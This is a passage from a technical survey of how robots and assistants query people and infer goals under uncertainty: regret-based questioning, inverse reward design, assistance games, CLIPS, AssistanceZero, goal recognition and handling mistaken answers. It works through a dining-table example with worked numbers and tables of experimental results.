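In the first plan, the robot crosses the carpet. With the carpet locked, the best plan is to move a box and open a door. With that box locked too, the robot moves a second box and opens the same door, and with both boxes locked, it walks around them and opens the door. A third box and another door appear in none of these plans, so the robot need not ask about them. The program can also skip a combination if a plan it has already found must still be the best, which here saves it from checking 11 of the 16 combinations.

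The robot may then ask one question that covers up to k features. For each possible question Q, the program calculates the worst-case regret:

R(Q) = max over π of [V(π) − V(π_Q)].

Here V is the value of a plan, and π is any of the plans found above that changes at most k unknown features. π_Q is the best plan the robot could safely use after asking Q if the user allowed only the changes π makes. The robot asks the question with the lowest R(Q).

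Suppose a robot fetching dishes has these four routes.

| Route | Permission needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The long way round | none | 10 |
| Across the rug | rug | 7 |
| Past the armchair, after moving it | armchair | 5 |
| Through the garden | garden door and flower bed | 2 |

If the robot can ask about one feature, it should choose the armchair. In the worst case, only the rug was free, and the regret is 10 − 7 = 3. Asking about anything else risks a regret of 5. If the robot can ask about two features, it should choose the garden door and the flower bed, because this pair risks a regret of only 5 and any other pair risks 8. The method finds this pair even though neither permission is useful alone. However, the method ignores probabilities, so the robot would ask about the flower bed even if the householder were almost certain to refuse.

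Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with a safe route along the edge and 10 carpets, any of which the user might want to keep clean. Their algorithm always found a question with the lowest worst-case regret, much faster than checking every possible question. A greedy method that added carpets to the question a few at a time did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few. The algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Choosing carefully mattered little when the robot could ask about almost all of them.

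### When no safe plan is known

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan the robot already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that starts without one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible.

Suppose there are two routes. Both cross a carpet, but one also requires moving a box and the other opening a door. The user has a 0.5 probability of allowing the robot to cross the carpet and a 0.6 probability of allowing each of the other actions. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. Picking the route most likely to be safe and starting with the permission most likely to be granted means asking about the box or the door first, which takes 2.24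 questions on average.

Zhang and colleagues find such questions by considering both possible answers. A "no" to changing a feature rules out every plan that changes it. To prove that a safe plan exists, the program lists the smallest sets of features that would block every plan if none of the features in the set could be changed. Here these sets are the carpet alone, and the box and door together. A "yes" to any feature in a set clears that set, and once every set is cleared, a safe plan must exist. The program scores each question by adding the expected share of sets that a "yes" would clear to the expected share of plans that a "no" would rule out. The carpet scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while the box and the door score 0.5 each.

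In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, this rule needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, calculating each question took about 41 seconds with the best strategy, far longer than with the rule. A rule that also estimated the probability that a safe plan existed came slightly closer to the best strategy.

The methods in both papers protect features that the designer has listed but hasn't classified. The 2020 paper assumes that the robot already has the list and that the human understands it. If the order of the receipts isn't on the list, the robot won't treat it as locked.

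### Preferences visible in the room

People have usually lived in a place before a robot arrives, and the state they leave it in is evidence of what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm that uses this evidence. (They are a different group from the one behind the table-setting robot.) For each possible set of preferences, the algorithm considers all the ways a person with those preferences might have acted, and adds up the probabilities of those that would leave the room as the robot finds it. It then chooses the preferences that best explain the room, taking into account how likely each set was beforehand, and combines them with the stated objective.

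Suppose a robot finds a householder's five receipts in date order. Someone who doesn't care about the order would leave them that way by chance once in 120 times. Assume someone who does care would do so 90% of the time. If the robot initially gave a probability of 0.1 that the householder cares, it should now raise that to about 0.92. It doesn't need to ask, but it must be able to represent the order.

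Shah and colleagues tested their method in small simulated rooms against a robot that followed the stated objective literally and two that penalized side effects.

| Test | Literal objective | Penalty for any change | Penalty for making states unreachable | Preferences inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
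| Pick apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase the person never went near | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Penalizing any change led the robot to break the train, because the train's position was one of the features it tried to keep constant. With the inference method, the robot did not treat the train's changing position as evidence of what the person wanted. The method failed with the distant vase because the person would have left the vase intact whether or not they cared about it. When the robot did not know where the person had started, it also considered routes on which the person would have broken the vase, and it then correctly avoided the vase.

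In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell cites this work for the claim that a robot will generally be "minimally invasive" towards things whose value it doesn't know. The experiments support a narrower claim. The robot left things alone when their condition was evidence that somebody wanted them that way, but without such evidence it broke the distant vase. It also picked apples and changed a battery without instructions, which is not minimally invasive. Shah and colleagues question whether a robot should carry out tasks it has inferred, since it might do them instead of the task it was given.

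Uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot cautious. Suppose changing the order of the receipts is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the householder, and carrying them in one armful saves 1 unit of effort. The average effect of the change is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected value jumbles the receipts to save the effort. Evidence that people have arranged things as they like them makes the robot cautious. If that evidence raises the probability that the householder wants the existing order to 0.92, the average effect is −8.4 and the robot keeps the receipts sorted.

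This evidence has gaps. For example, people need the oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want to keep it. The 2019 method also needed hand-written features and a correct model of how actions work. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with learned models that simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, their program could reproduce a skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it, though this is a different test from noticing what to leave alone.

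### The stated goal as evidence

An instruction is also evidence, and its meaning depends on the situation its author had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer chooses an objective that works well in the environments the designer expects. In their model,

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated objective produces in the expected environment. A higher β means that the designer is better at writing objectives. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated objective to the true one.

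The dining-table goal test requires only dishes and cutlery. If its designer was thinking of empty tables, the test would have worked equally well whether or not the designer cared about papers, so the omission of papers is no evidence that they don't matter. The omission would be much stronger evidence if the designer had tested the robot on tables covered in papers and still not mentioned them.

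Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps. The designer wrote an objective for maps with dirt and grass, but the robot then had to cross maps where 5% of the squares were lava. A robot that followed the objective literally often went through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had no feature for lava and had to work from raw numerical observations of the ground. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first labelled each square as one of the familiar kinds of terrain, because the classifier mislabelled some lava squares.

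The robot avoided lava because it planned for the worst of the objectives it still considered possible. Planning for their average would have ignored the uncertainty. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that people would like, such as a large pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important for this reason. They also warned that the method works poorly if no objective the robot considers is close to the true one. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for example, a simple weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express what the designer wanted.

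### Optimizing an incomplete objective

An omission may do little harm if the robot has no reason to touch what was left out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a case where it does have a reason. A person values L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only J < L of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but all the attributes compete for limited resources.

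If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes, and get a higher score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. With 5 of each, the total is 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, optimizing any two of the four attributes eventually left people worse off than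 at the start.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in others. Then, however low a level of utility we choose, fully optimizing any incomplete objective pushes the person's utility down to that level or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. A robot laying one table won't do unlimited damage, but the same trade-off applies because keeping the receipts sorted takes effort and the robot's objective rewards saving effort.

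However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can gain from the robot's work, even under adversarial assumptions, by updating the objective at regular intervals based on the current state of the world. Another remedy is an objective that refers to the whole state, which discourages unnecessary changes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that propose limiting how strongly a system optimizes.

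Including the wrong thing in an objective can also be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose objective gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate step. In its main example, the final goal gives a much larger reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a long period without reward. The agent therefore gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step forever, like a robot that collects the dishes but never lays the table.

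### Asking before an irreversible step

Revising an objective after seeing the results works only if the person can recover from any damage. Suppose carrying the receipts carefully costs 3 more than taking them in one armful, and there is a 0.1 chance that their order matters.

| If the order is lost | Best average extra cost without asking | Average extra cost after asking | Value of the question |
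|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can restore it for 4 | 0.4 (one armful) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Nobody can restore it, a loss of 40 | 3 (carry carefully) | 0.3 | 2.7 |

If the receipts have page numbers, the robot may as well start without asking and fix any mistake later. If nobody can restore their order, the question is worth 27 times as much, and the robot has to ask before picking up the receipts.

The robots of Singh and colleagues asked about states they had already reached, which is too late for this kind of mistake. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the program ask about imagined behaviour instead. It first learns from recorded experience how the environment works, then generates possible sequences of events and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these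 labels. The program generates four types of sequence:

- ones on which the networks disagree most;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the networks wrongly consider good;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- ones that are unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

The program also favours sequences that are likely to occur in its model of the environment. Without this preference, it can produce images that mean nothing to the user, but if the preference is too strong, it produces only ordinary scenes with little to learn from. After each round of labels, the program retrains the networks and generates new sequences. The robot starts acting on what it has learned only when the user is satisfied with the predictions.

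Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In a navigation task, the program learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time, because those methods had discovered none of the unsafe states. The test also included new starting positions, and the new method performed at least twice as well as the alternatives.

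A picture of an imagined outcome can also reveal an omission that a question in words would not. A householder who says "yes" when asked whether the papers may go in the cupboard would probably object to a picture of the receipts in a jumbled heap there, even if the robot has no feature for their order. This works only if the robot's world model is detailed enough to produce the heap and the householder can judge the scene from a picture.

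The model also needs training data. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random actions in the training environment, which would risk breaking things in a room full of vases. They suggest using recordings of safe behaviour by experts instead, but such recordings may contain few examples of what happens when something breaks.

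## Acting and asking over many steps

So far, the dining-table robot has chosen whole plans, and the householder has only answered its questions. In practice, the householder may be working in the same room. The robot can then take one action, see what the householder does next, and choose again. Everything the householder does is evidence about the goal, so the problem changes from finding a whole plan to choosing one action at a time without being told the goal.

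### Hidden-goal decision processes

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call their model of this situation a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A person and an assistant take turns to act, and the assistant may also do nothing. The model consists of:

- a set of states S and a finite set of possible goals G;
- the person's actions A and the assistant's actions A′;
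- T(s,g,a,s′), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ when the goal is g;
- R(s,g,a), the reward for each action, from the person's point of view;
- π(a|s,g), the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in state s;
- I_S and I_G, the probabilities of each starting state and each goal.

The person has one goal throughout. The assistant sees the state and the person's actions but not the goal, and it tries to maximize the expected total reward. After each of the person's actions, it updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

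P(g | history, a) ∝ P(g | history) × π(a | s,g).

Suppose the robot gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the rules "papers may stay", "papers must leave the table" and "papers must be in the cupboard". The householder then picks up a few of the papers. If someone following the first rule would do this 10% of the time, and someone following either of the other rules would do it 50% of the time, the robot's probabilities become about 0.12, 0.59 and 0.29.

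If the assistant knew the goal, it could solve an ordinary Markov decision process. Because it doesn't, the model is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. This special case is still hard, even though only the goal is hidden and the goal never changes. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the result of every action is certain. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder. In the problems used for the proof, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas most people's actions reveal more.

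### A bound on wrong offers

Fern and colleagues also studied a narrower model in which the assistant can only offer help with the person's next action, such as opening a door before the person reaches it. The person accepts if the action suits their goal and otherwise ignores the offer, with no penalty. Each accepted offer earns a reward of 1, so the assistant's regret relative to one that knows the goal is the number of wrong offers.

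The best strategy is still PSPACE-complete to find, but a short-sighted one does nearly as well. The assistant keeps every goal that is consistent with the person's actions so far, weighted by its initial probability, and offers the action that suits the most weight. The number of wrong offers is limited for the following reasons:

1. Suppose the assistant offers action h and the person takes action a instead. The true goal then accepts a but not h, so the assistant can drop every other kind of goal.
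2. The goals that accept h had at least as much weight as those that accept a, or the assistant would have offered a.
3. The remaining goals therefore weigh no more than the ones that accept h, which the assistant has just dropped. At least half of the weight has gone.
4. After n wrong offers, at most 2⁻ⁿ of the weight is left. The true goal, with initial probability p, is still part of it, so n is at most log₂(1/p).

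The average of this limit over the goals is the entropy of the initial distribution, a measure of uncertainty in bits. This average is 3 wrong offers for eight equally likely recipes and about 1.5 for the three rules about papers. An assistant that knows nothing about the probabilities can treat all goals as equally likely, and it will then never make more than log₂|G| wrong offers. Fern and colleagues showed that in some problems every strategy makes at least half that many on average.

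The bound depends on wrong offers doing no harm. A person can walk past an open door, but can't ignore the damage if a robot mixes up their sorted receipts.

### What assistance games add

In a hidden-goal process, the person's policy is a fixed part of the problem. Fern and colleagues assume that the person is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. An assistance game makes the person a second player. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for the human H and another for the assistant R, transition probabilities, a discount factor γ, and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. At the start, the game draws a state and a parameter θ, which only the human sees. At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward. They try to maximize

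J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)].

The human's policy π_H depends on the state and θ. The assistant's policy π_R depends on everything the assistant has seen so far, but not on θ.

A person who shares the robot's reward and knows that it is learning can benefit from teaching it. Suppose three stacks of papers belong in the cupboard, and the person has time for one job before leaving the rest to the robot. By watching the person carry the first stack to the cupboard, the robot can learn where the other two go. It would learn nothing from watching the person lay the cutlery, because every version of the goal requires that. Someone working alone would have no reason to start with the papers. Hadfield-Menell found that solutions in which the person teaches can be much more efficient than imitation-based methods.

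A robot that expects teaching can also learn from its absence. If the householder lays the cutlery, the robot may conclude that the papers can stay, since otherwise the householder would have moved a stack. The robot will be wrong if the householder chose the cutlery only because the drawer was close. Hadfield-Menell analysed a related case, in which a robot helps someone who is still finding out which of several options is best. The person's choices can work purely as signals, which lets the pair learn as well as possible. If the robot interprets the signals using a different code from the person's, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

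Solving the full game means finding a policy for both players at once. Most practical systems instead assume a particular human policy and look for the assistant's best response. This turns the game back into a POMDP in which the human no longer adapts to the assistant.

### An approximation that gives questions no value

Even with a fixed human policy, an exact solution is usually out of reach. A common approximation, called QMDP or hindsight optimization, assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will vanish after the next step. Let Q_g(s,a) be the expected cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for goal g. The robot takes the action with the lowest average,

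Σ P(g) Q_g(s,a), summed over all goals g.

This is fast because each goal gives an ordinary planning problem. It also lets the robot help with several goals at once, for example by laying the dishes and cutlery first.

Uncertainty about the goal becomes a problem when the possible goals require different actions. Suppose the robot has laid the table and still gives the rules probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It can move the papers only once, and a rejected table costs 20. Asking where the papers may go costs 1, and waiting one turn costs 0.5.

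| Next action | Papers may stay | Must leave the table | Must be in the cupboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the papers and finish | 0 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Move them to a chair | 1 | 1 | 21 | 5 |
| Move them to the cupboard | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

The robot waits because the approximation assumes the robot will know the rule next turn whatever it does, so an informative question scores no better than a pause with the same penalty. If the householder does nothing in the meantime, the robot's beliefs stay the same and it waits again. Increasing the penalty for waiting wouldn't solve this, because a question about the weather would score as well as one about the papers.

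Looking further ahead solves this problem. If the robot simulates its next two actions before applying the approximation, waiting scores 2.7 and asking scores 2.2. Lower is better, so it asks. Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of look-ahead to be enough to handle questions, but they didn't include any in their experiments.

They tested two versions of the approximation with 12 computer science students. One used costs calculated in advance, and the other simulated the user finishing the task alone after each possible action by the assistant. In the first task, users crossed a grid of rooms to fetch something while the assistant opened doors. In the second, they cooked one of eight recipes while the assistant fetched, mixed and heated ingredients. The assistant couldn't pour, because pouring is irreversible. The table compares the number of actions users took with the number an ideal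 user would need alone.

| Task and version | Ideal user alone | With the assistant | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, costs in advance | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doors, simulation | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen, costs in advance | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen, simulation | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the kitchen, the version with costs calculated in advance tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, which probably explains why it saved less. With simulated users, looking three steps ahead raised the saving on the door task from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen it made no significant difference. Neither task included questions, so we can infer little from these results about how far ahead a robot needs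 to look to ask well.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani used the same approximation for robots that share control with a person. In one experiment, users steered a robot arm holding a fork towards a bite of food on a plate, and the robot wasn't told which bite they wanted. The usual method predicts a single goal and starts helping once confidence in the prediction is high enough. This took 29.4 seconds on average, and the method helped for only 31% of the time. Javdani's robot minimized the expected cost over all the bites, so it could turn the fork the right way and move towards the food from the start. Users said this early help was the most useful, because it covered the slowest part of the task.

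In a second experiment, the user wrapped one box while the robot had to stamp a different one. The robot could start on a box the user probably didn't want, without being sure which one the user wanted. Across the user studies, Javdani's method reached goals faster than methods that predict a single goal. It also needed less input from users and reduced their idle time and their collisions with the robot.

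Speed was another reason for choosing the approximation. The robot updated its actions 50 times a second, but general POMDP solvers for continuous movements could take several seconds to choose one, which would make a robot arm feel unresponsive.

### Asking about rewards before acting

Questions have a larger role in Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their program knows how actions work but knows each reward only within bounds, and it narrows the bounds by asking the user before it settles on a policy. Since a policy may visit a state many times, they describe it by f(s,a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then r·f, the sum of every reward multiplied by its frequency. For a set ℛ of possible reward functions, the worst-case regret of f is

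MR(f) = max over r in ℛ and policies g of (r·g − r·f),

and the program looks for the policy with the lowest MR. This is the minimax-regret rule from the choice between two routes, extended to policies whose actions have uncertain results.

Ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards one step at a time, can't find this policy. It would allow the worst case to use a different reward for the same action at every step, although the user has only one reward function. Regan and Boutilier instead alternate between two calculations:

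1. Find the policy with the lowest regret against a short list of reward functions and rival policies.
2. Find the reward function and rival that give this policy its highest regret. If that regret is no higher than in step 1, stop. Otherwise add the pair to the list and return to step 1.

Step 2 takes most of the time because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier found that an approximation was nearly as good for choosing questions.

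In each question, the machine asks whether a reward is at least b, the midpoint of that reward's current bounds, so either answer halves the gap. The simplest rule is to ask about the reward with the widest gap. A second rule is to multiply each gap by how often the current policy or its worst-case rival takes the action, then ask about the reward with the highest result. Suppose the robot could store the papers in the attic at a cost between 15 and 100. Under the first rule, it might ask about the attic even though the cupboard is certainly better. Under the second, the attic would have a weight of zero because neither policy uses it.

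Under either rule, the machine can still waste questions on steps that two plans share. In the earlier toll-road example, it would ask about the toll at least twice before asking about a cost that could change the choice. Weighting each gap by the difference in how often the two policies take that step would avoid this.

Regan and Boutilier tested their method on random decision processes and on problems from autonomic computing, where computer systems manage themselves. The method found near-optimal policies while much of the reward function remained imprecise. Calculating the regret is the main obstacle to solving larger problems. Listing every policy that is best for some possible reward function can speed up the calculation, but *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* reports that there are usually too many such policies. Regan and Boutilier instead keep a smaller list and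 change it as the answers come in.

### CLIPS: combining actions with instructions

People often give instructions that make sense only in light of what they are doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that interprets a person's instructions and actions together. In one of their test problems, which is much like the dining table example, the user puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

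CLIPS assumes that the user has a joint plan for the user and the program, follows their own part of it, and sometimes mentions a few important steps. For every possible goal, the program computes a joint plan and calculates how likely the user's actions are under that plan. It then lists the commands the user might have given, and a language model estimates how likely each command is to produce the words the user said. The program combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each goal.

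The assistant leaves its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it would treat that as part of the user's plan and conclude that the user's goal probably needed no help.

CLIPS chooses actions with the same approximation as Javdani's robot, so it minimizes expected cost and assigns no value to asking questions. It also can't ask them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions for future work and note that these would require the assistant to plan over its own future beliefs.

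The tests used 30 problems in a game of doors and keys, where the goal was one of four gems, and 25 problems in a simulated home, with 6 to 12 possible tasks. They compared CLIPS with versions of it that used only the actions or only the words, and with programs that took the instruction literally. The game tests also included GPT-4V, an early model that handles both images and text. The table gives the results for the game, where "helpful actions" refers to the keys and doors that an optimal assistant would have dealt with.

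| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Helpful actions chosen | Plan length compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal, choosing the most efficient reading | – | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 26% | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 85% | – |

In the simulated home, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone. The other methods' plans there were 30% to 48% longer.

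The 100 human raters each watched 15 of the game problems and judged what the user wanted and how the robot should help. CLIPS's choices of how to help correlated at 0.96 with the raters' average. But none of the raters received help from CLIPS. The user in the experiments was a program that followed a joint plan to the true goal, as CLIPS assumes people do.

CLIPS could not have reached a probability of 1 on every problem, because the evidence sometimes fitted several gems equally well. It could often help anyway. For example, when the user asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both likely gems. A question would be useful when no single action suits all the likely goals.

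### AssistanceZero: more goals than a program can list

CLIPS computes a plan for every possible goal, which is practical for 12 goals but not for the number of houses someone might want to build. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft-based building game, a human builds a house from blocks on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and the assistant helps without seeing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

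At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain 1 point when an action brings the building one block closer to the design, and lose 1 point when an action takes it further away. The assistant has no action for asking a question.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant could easily build a house when it knew the design, but it was almost useless when the design was hidden. At first nearly every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. The shared reward also depended on the human's actions, which made it hard to tell whether the assistant had helped.

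AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program for board games that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate them. AlphaZero is given the rules and the reward, but an assistant isn't told what the human will do or which blocks are right. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the human's actions and the rewards as well, and the tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

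They tested the assistants on 1,000 runs with designs that had not appeared in training. The human in these runs was a program trained to imitate people.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

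The simulated human did 21% less building than when working alone, and the pair finished more of the house. After training, the assistant did equally well without the tree search, so the search was mainly useful for training the network.

These runs used the same simulated human as the training, which favours the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an assistant with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. The players rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as a human expert.

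Although the assistant can't ask questions, it learns from corrections. Once, when it built the walls too tall, the player broke one block and the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. Placing a block can therefore provide some of the information that a question would. Because the tree search predicts the player's reactions, it can in principle favour an action for what the reaction would reveal, which QMDP cannot do. Such experiments do little harm in this game, unlike with the receipts, because breaking a wrong block earns back the point lost by placing it.

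### Watching or asking

Researchers often study goal recognition, which means working out what someone is trying to do from their actions, because asking would interrupt the person. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, point out that a mobile robot cannot keep questioning a nearby worker who is concentrating on a task. Javdani notes that people may also be unable to give a precise answer, such as exactly where they want to put an object.

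Suppose waiting costs w per turn, and in each turn the householder has a probability p of doing something that shows where the papers belong. Waiting for this costs w/p on average, so watching is better than asking if w/p is less than c, the cost of asking. With w = 0.5 and c = 1, the robot should watch if p is above 0.5. If the householder is on the phone and a question would cost 4, asking is not worthwhile, because knowing the rule saves only 2.8. The robot should then watch if p is above about 0.18 and otherwise use the cupboard.

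Shen and colleagues' helper watches a person's movements to infer their goal and acts to help them reach it. It breaks each possible goal into subtasks, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and compares the person's route with the shortest way to do each one. If the route is Δ steps longer than necessary for a subtask, that subtask gets a weight of exp(−Δ). For example, if the route fits one subtask perfectly and is two steps too long for another, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The helper then works on the subtask with the highest expected saving over all the goals. In one example with two possible goals, the person needs 17 steps alone. After a few steps, the helper gives the true goal a probability of about 0.8 and opens a door in advance, which reduces the total to 11 steps. In a grid world, the method was significantly more efficient than existing algorithms.

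Watching can also take time from a machine's other work. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) describes a robot that has to clean a bathroom and fetch food while working out which door a person will leave by. The robot can see the person only from certain places, so it has to divide its time between watching and its chores. In the experiments, the best strategies balanced the two.

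A robot that moves to see better also has to decide what is worth seeing. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues) gives the example of an observer that can place one sensor on a map to work out which of two destinations a person is heading for. A sensor on the best route to both destinations would almost certainly detect the person but wouldn't show where they were going. A sensor on the route to only one is more useful, and the person's absence there is evidence for the other destination. In the paper's grid experiments, an observer that used tree search to choose its movements identified goals significantly better than a passive one and about as well as a simpler method designed specifically for that setting.

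In their model, the person doesn't know about the observer or react to it. This simplifies the inference but excludes the teaching that assistance games allow. A householder who knows that the robot is watching might stop to hold up a sheet of paper and point at the cupboard, and a program that interprets all movement as efficient could misread the pause.

Some goals don't show in behaviour. If the householder has left the papers for the robot to deal with, p is zero and the robot could watch all evening without learning where they go. A machine can also combine watching with asking. Shen and colleagues cite POMCoP, an earlier system that infers a partner's intentions from their actions and asks only selectively. It significantly shortened pursuit tasks by planning over its own future beliefs.

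## Wrong, uninformed and steered answers

The earlier procedures treat every answer as true and never reconsider it. But a householder can make a mistake, may be unable to see what the robot is asking about, or may say "yes" only because of how the robot phrased the question.

### Mistaken answers

Suppose the householder gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that plan B (papers on a chair) is acceptable. By Bayes' rule,

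P(B acceptable | "yes") = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97

P(B acceptable | "no") = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

A "no" makes B unlikely but no longer removes it from G+, the set of possible goals. Further refusals lower its probability, but never to zero. The distance to the nearest possible goal is still an admissible heuristic, but refusals no longer improve it. The program also has to keep a refused plan as a candidate while it extends the path.

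The first step of the optimality proof fails because it relied on the returned plan ending in a confirmed goal. A designer can get a weaker guarantee by treating a state as confirmed or ruled out once the probability of being wrong about it is at most δ. If the proof depends on n such judgements, the plan is optimal with probability at least 1 − nδ. In the earlier run with cost bounds, the householder refused A (papers on the table) and accepted B. If A had a prior probability of 0.4 of being acceptable, independently of B, there is now a 0.07 chance that A is acceptable and a 0.03 chance that B isn't. B is therefore the best acceptable plan with probability at least 0.90. If the robot asks each question twice and gets the same answer both times, this rises to about 0.99.

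Asking again to be more certain may not be worth the cost. Suppose B costs exactly 7, F (the cupboard) costs exactly 10, and a rejected table adds 20. The question about B was worth 2.4 when answers were reliable, but is worth 1.82 when one answer in ten is wrong. After a "no", asking again is worth nothing, because a "yes" would only bring B's probability back to 0.8, where the cupboard is still the better choice. After a "yes", asking again is worth 0.12. If a question costs 1, the robot should ask once and accept the remaining risk.

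Repeating a question also helps only if the mistakes are independent. A householder who imagined a neat stack of receipts the first time will probably imagine it again, so the robot should show them a picture of the receipts instead.

The robot has to assume some error rate too, though its choice may not depend much on the exact figure. Here it should use the chair after a "yes" and the cupboard after a "no" for any error rate below about 41%. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found something similar in *Should Robots be Obedient?* for a robot that learns from a person's orders. They used a common model of human error, in which the probability of an order is proportional to exp(value/β), so mistakes that lose more value are rarer and a higher β means more mistakes. A robot that acts on the preferences that best fit the orders chooses the same actions whatever β it assumes. A robot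 that averages over all possible preferences, which is the best method when the model is right, can choose badly if it assumes the wrong β.

### "May I go on?"

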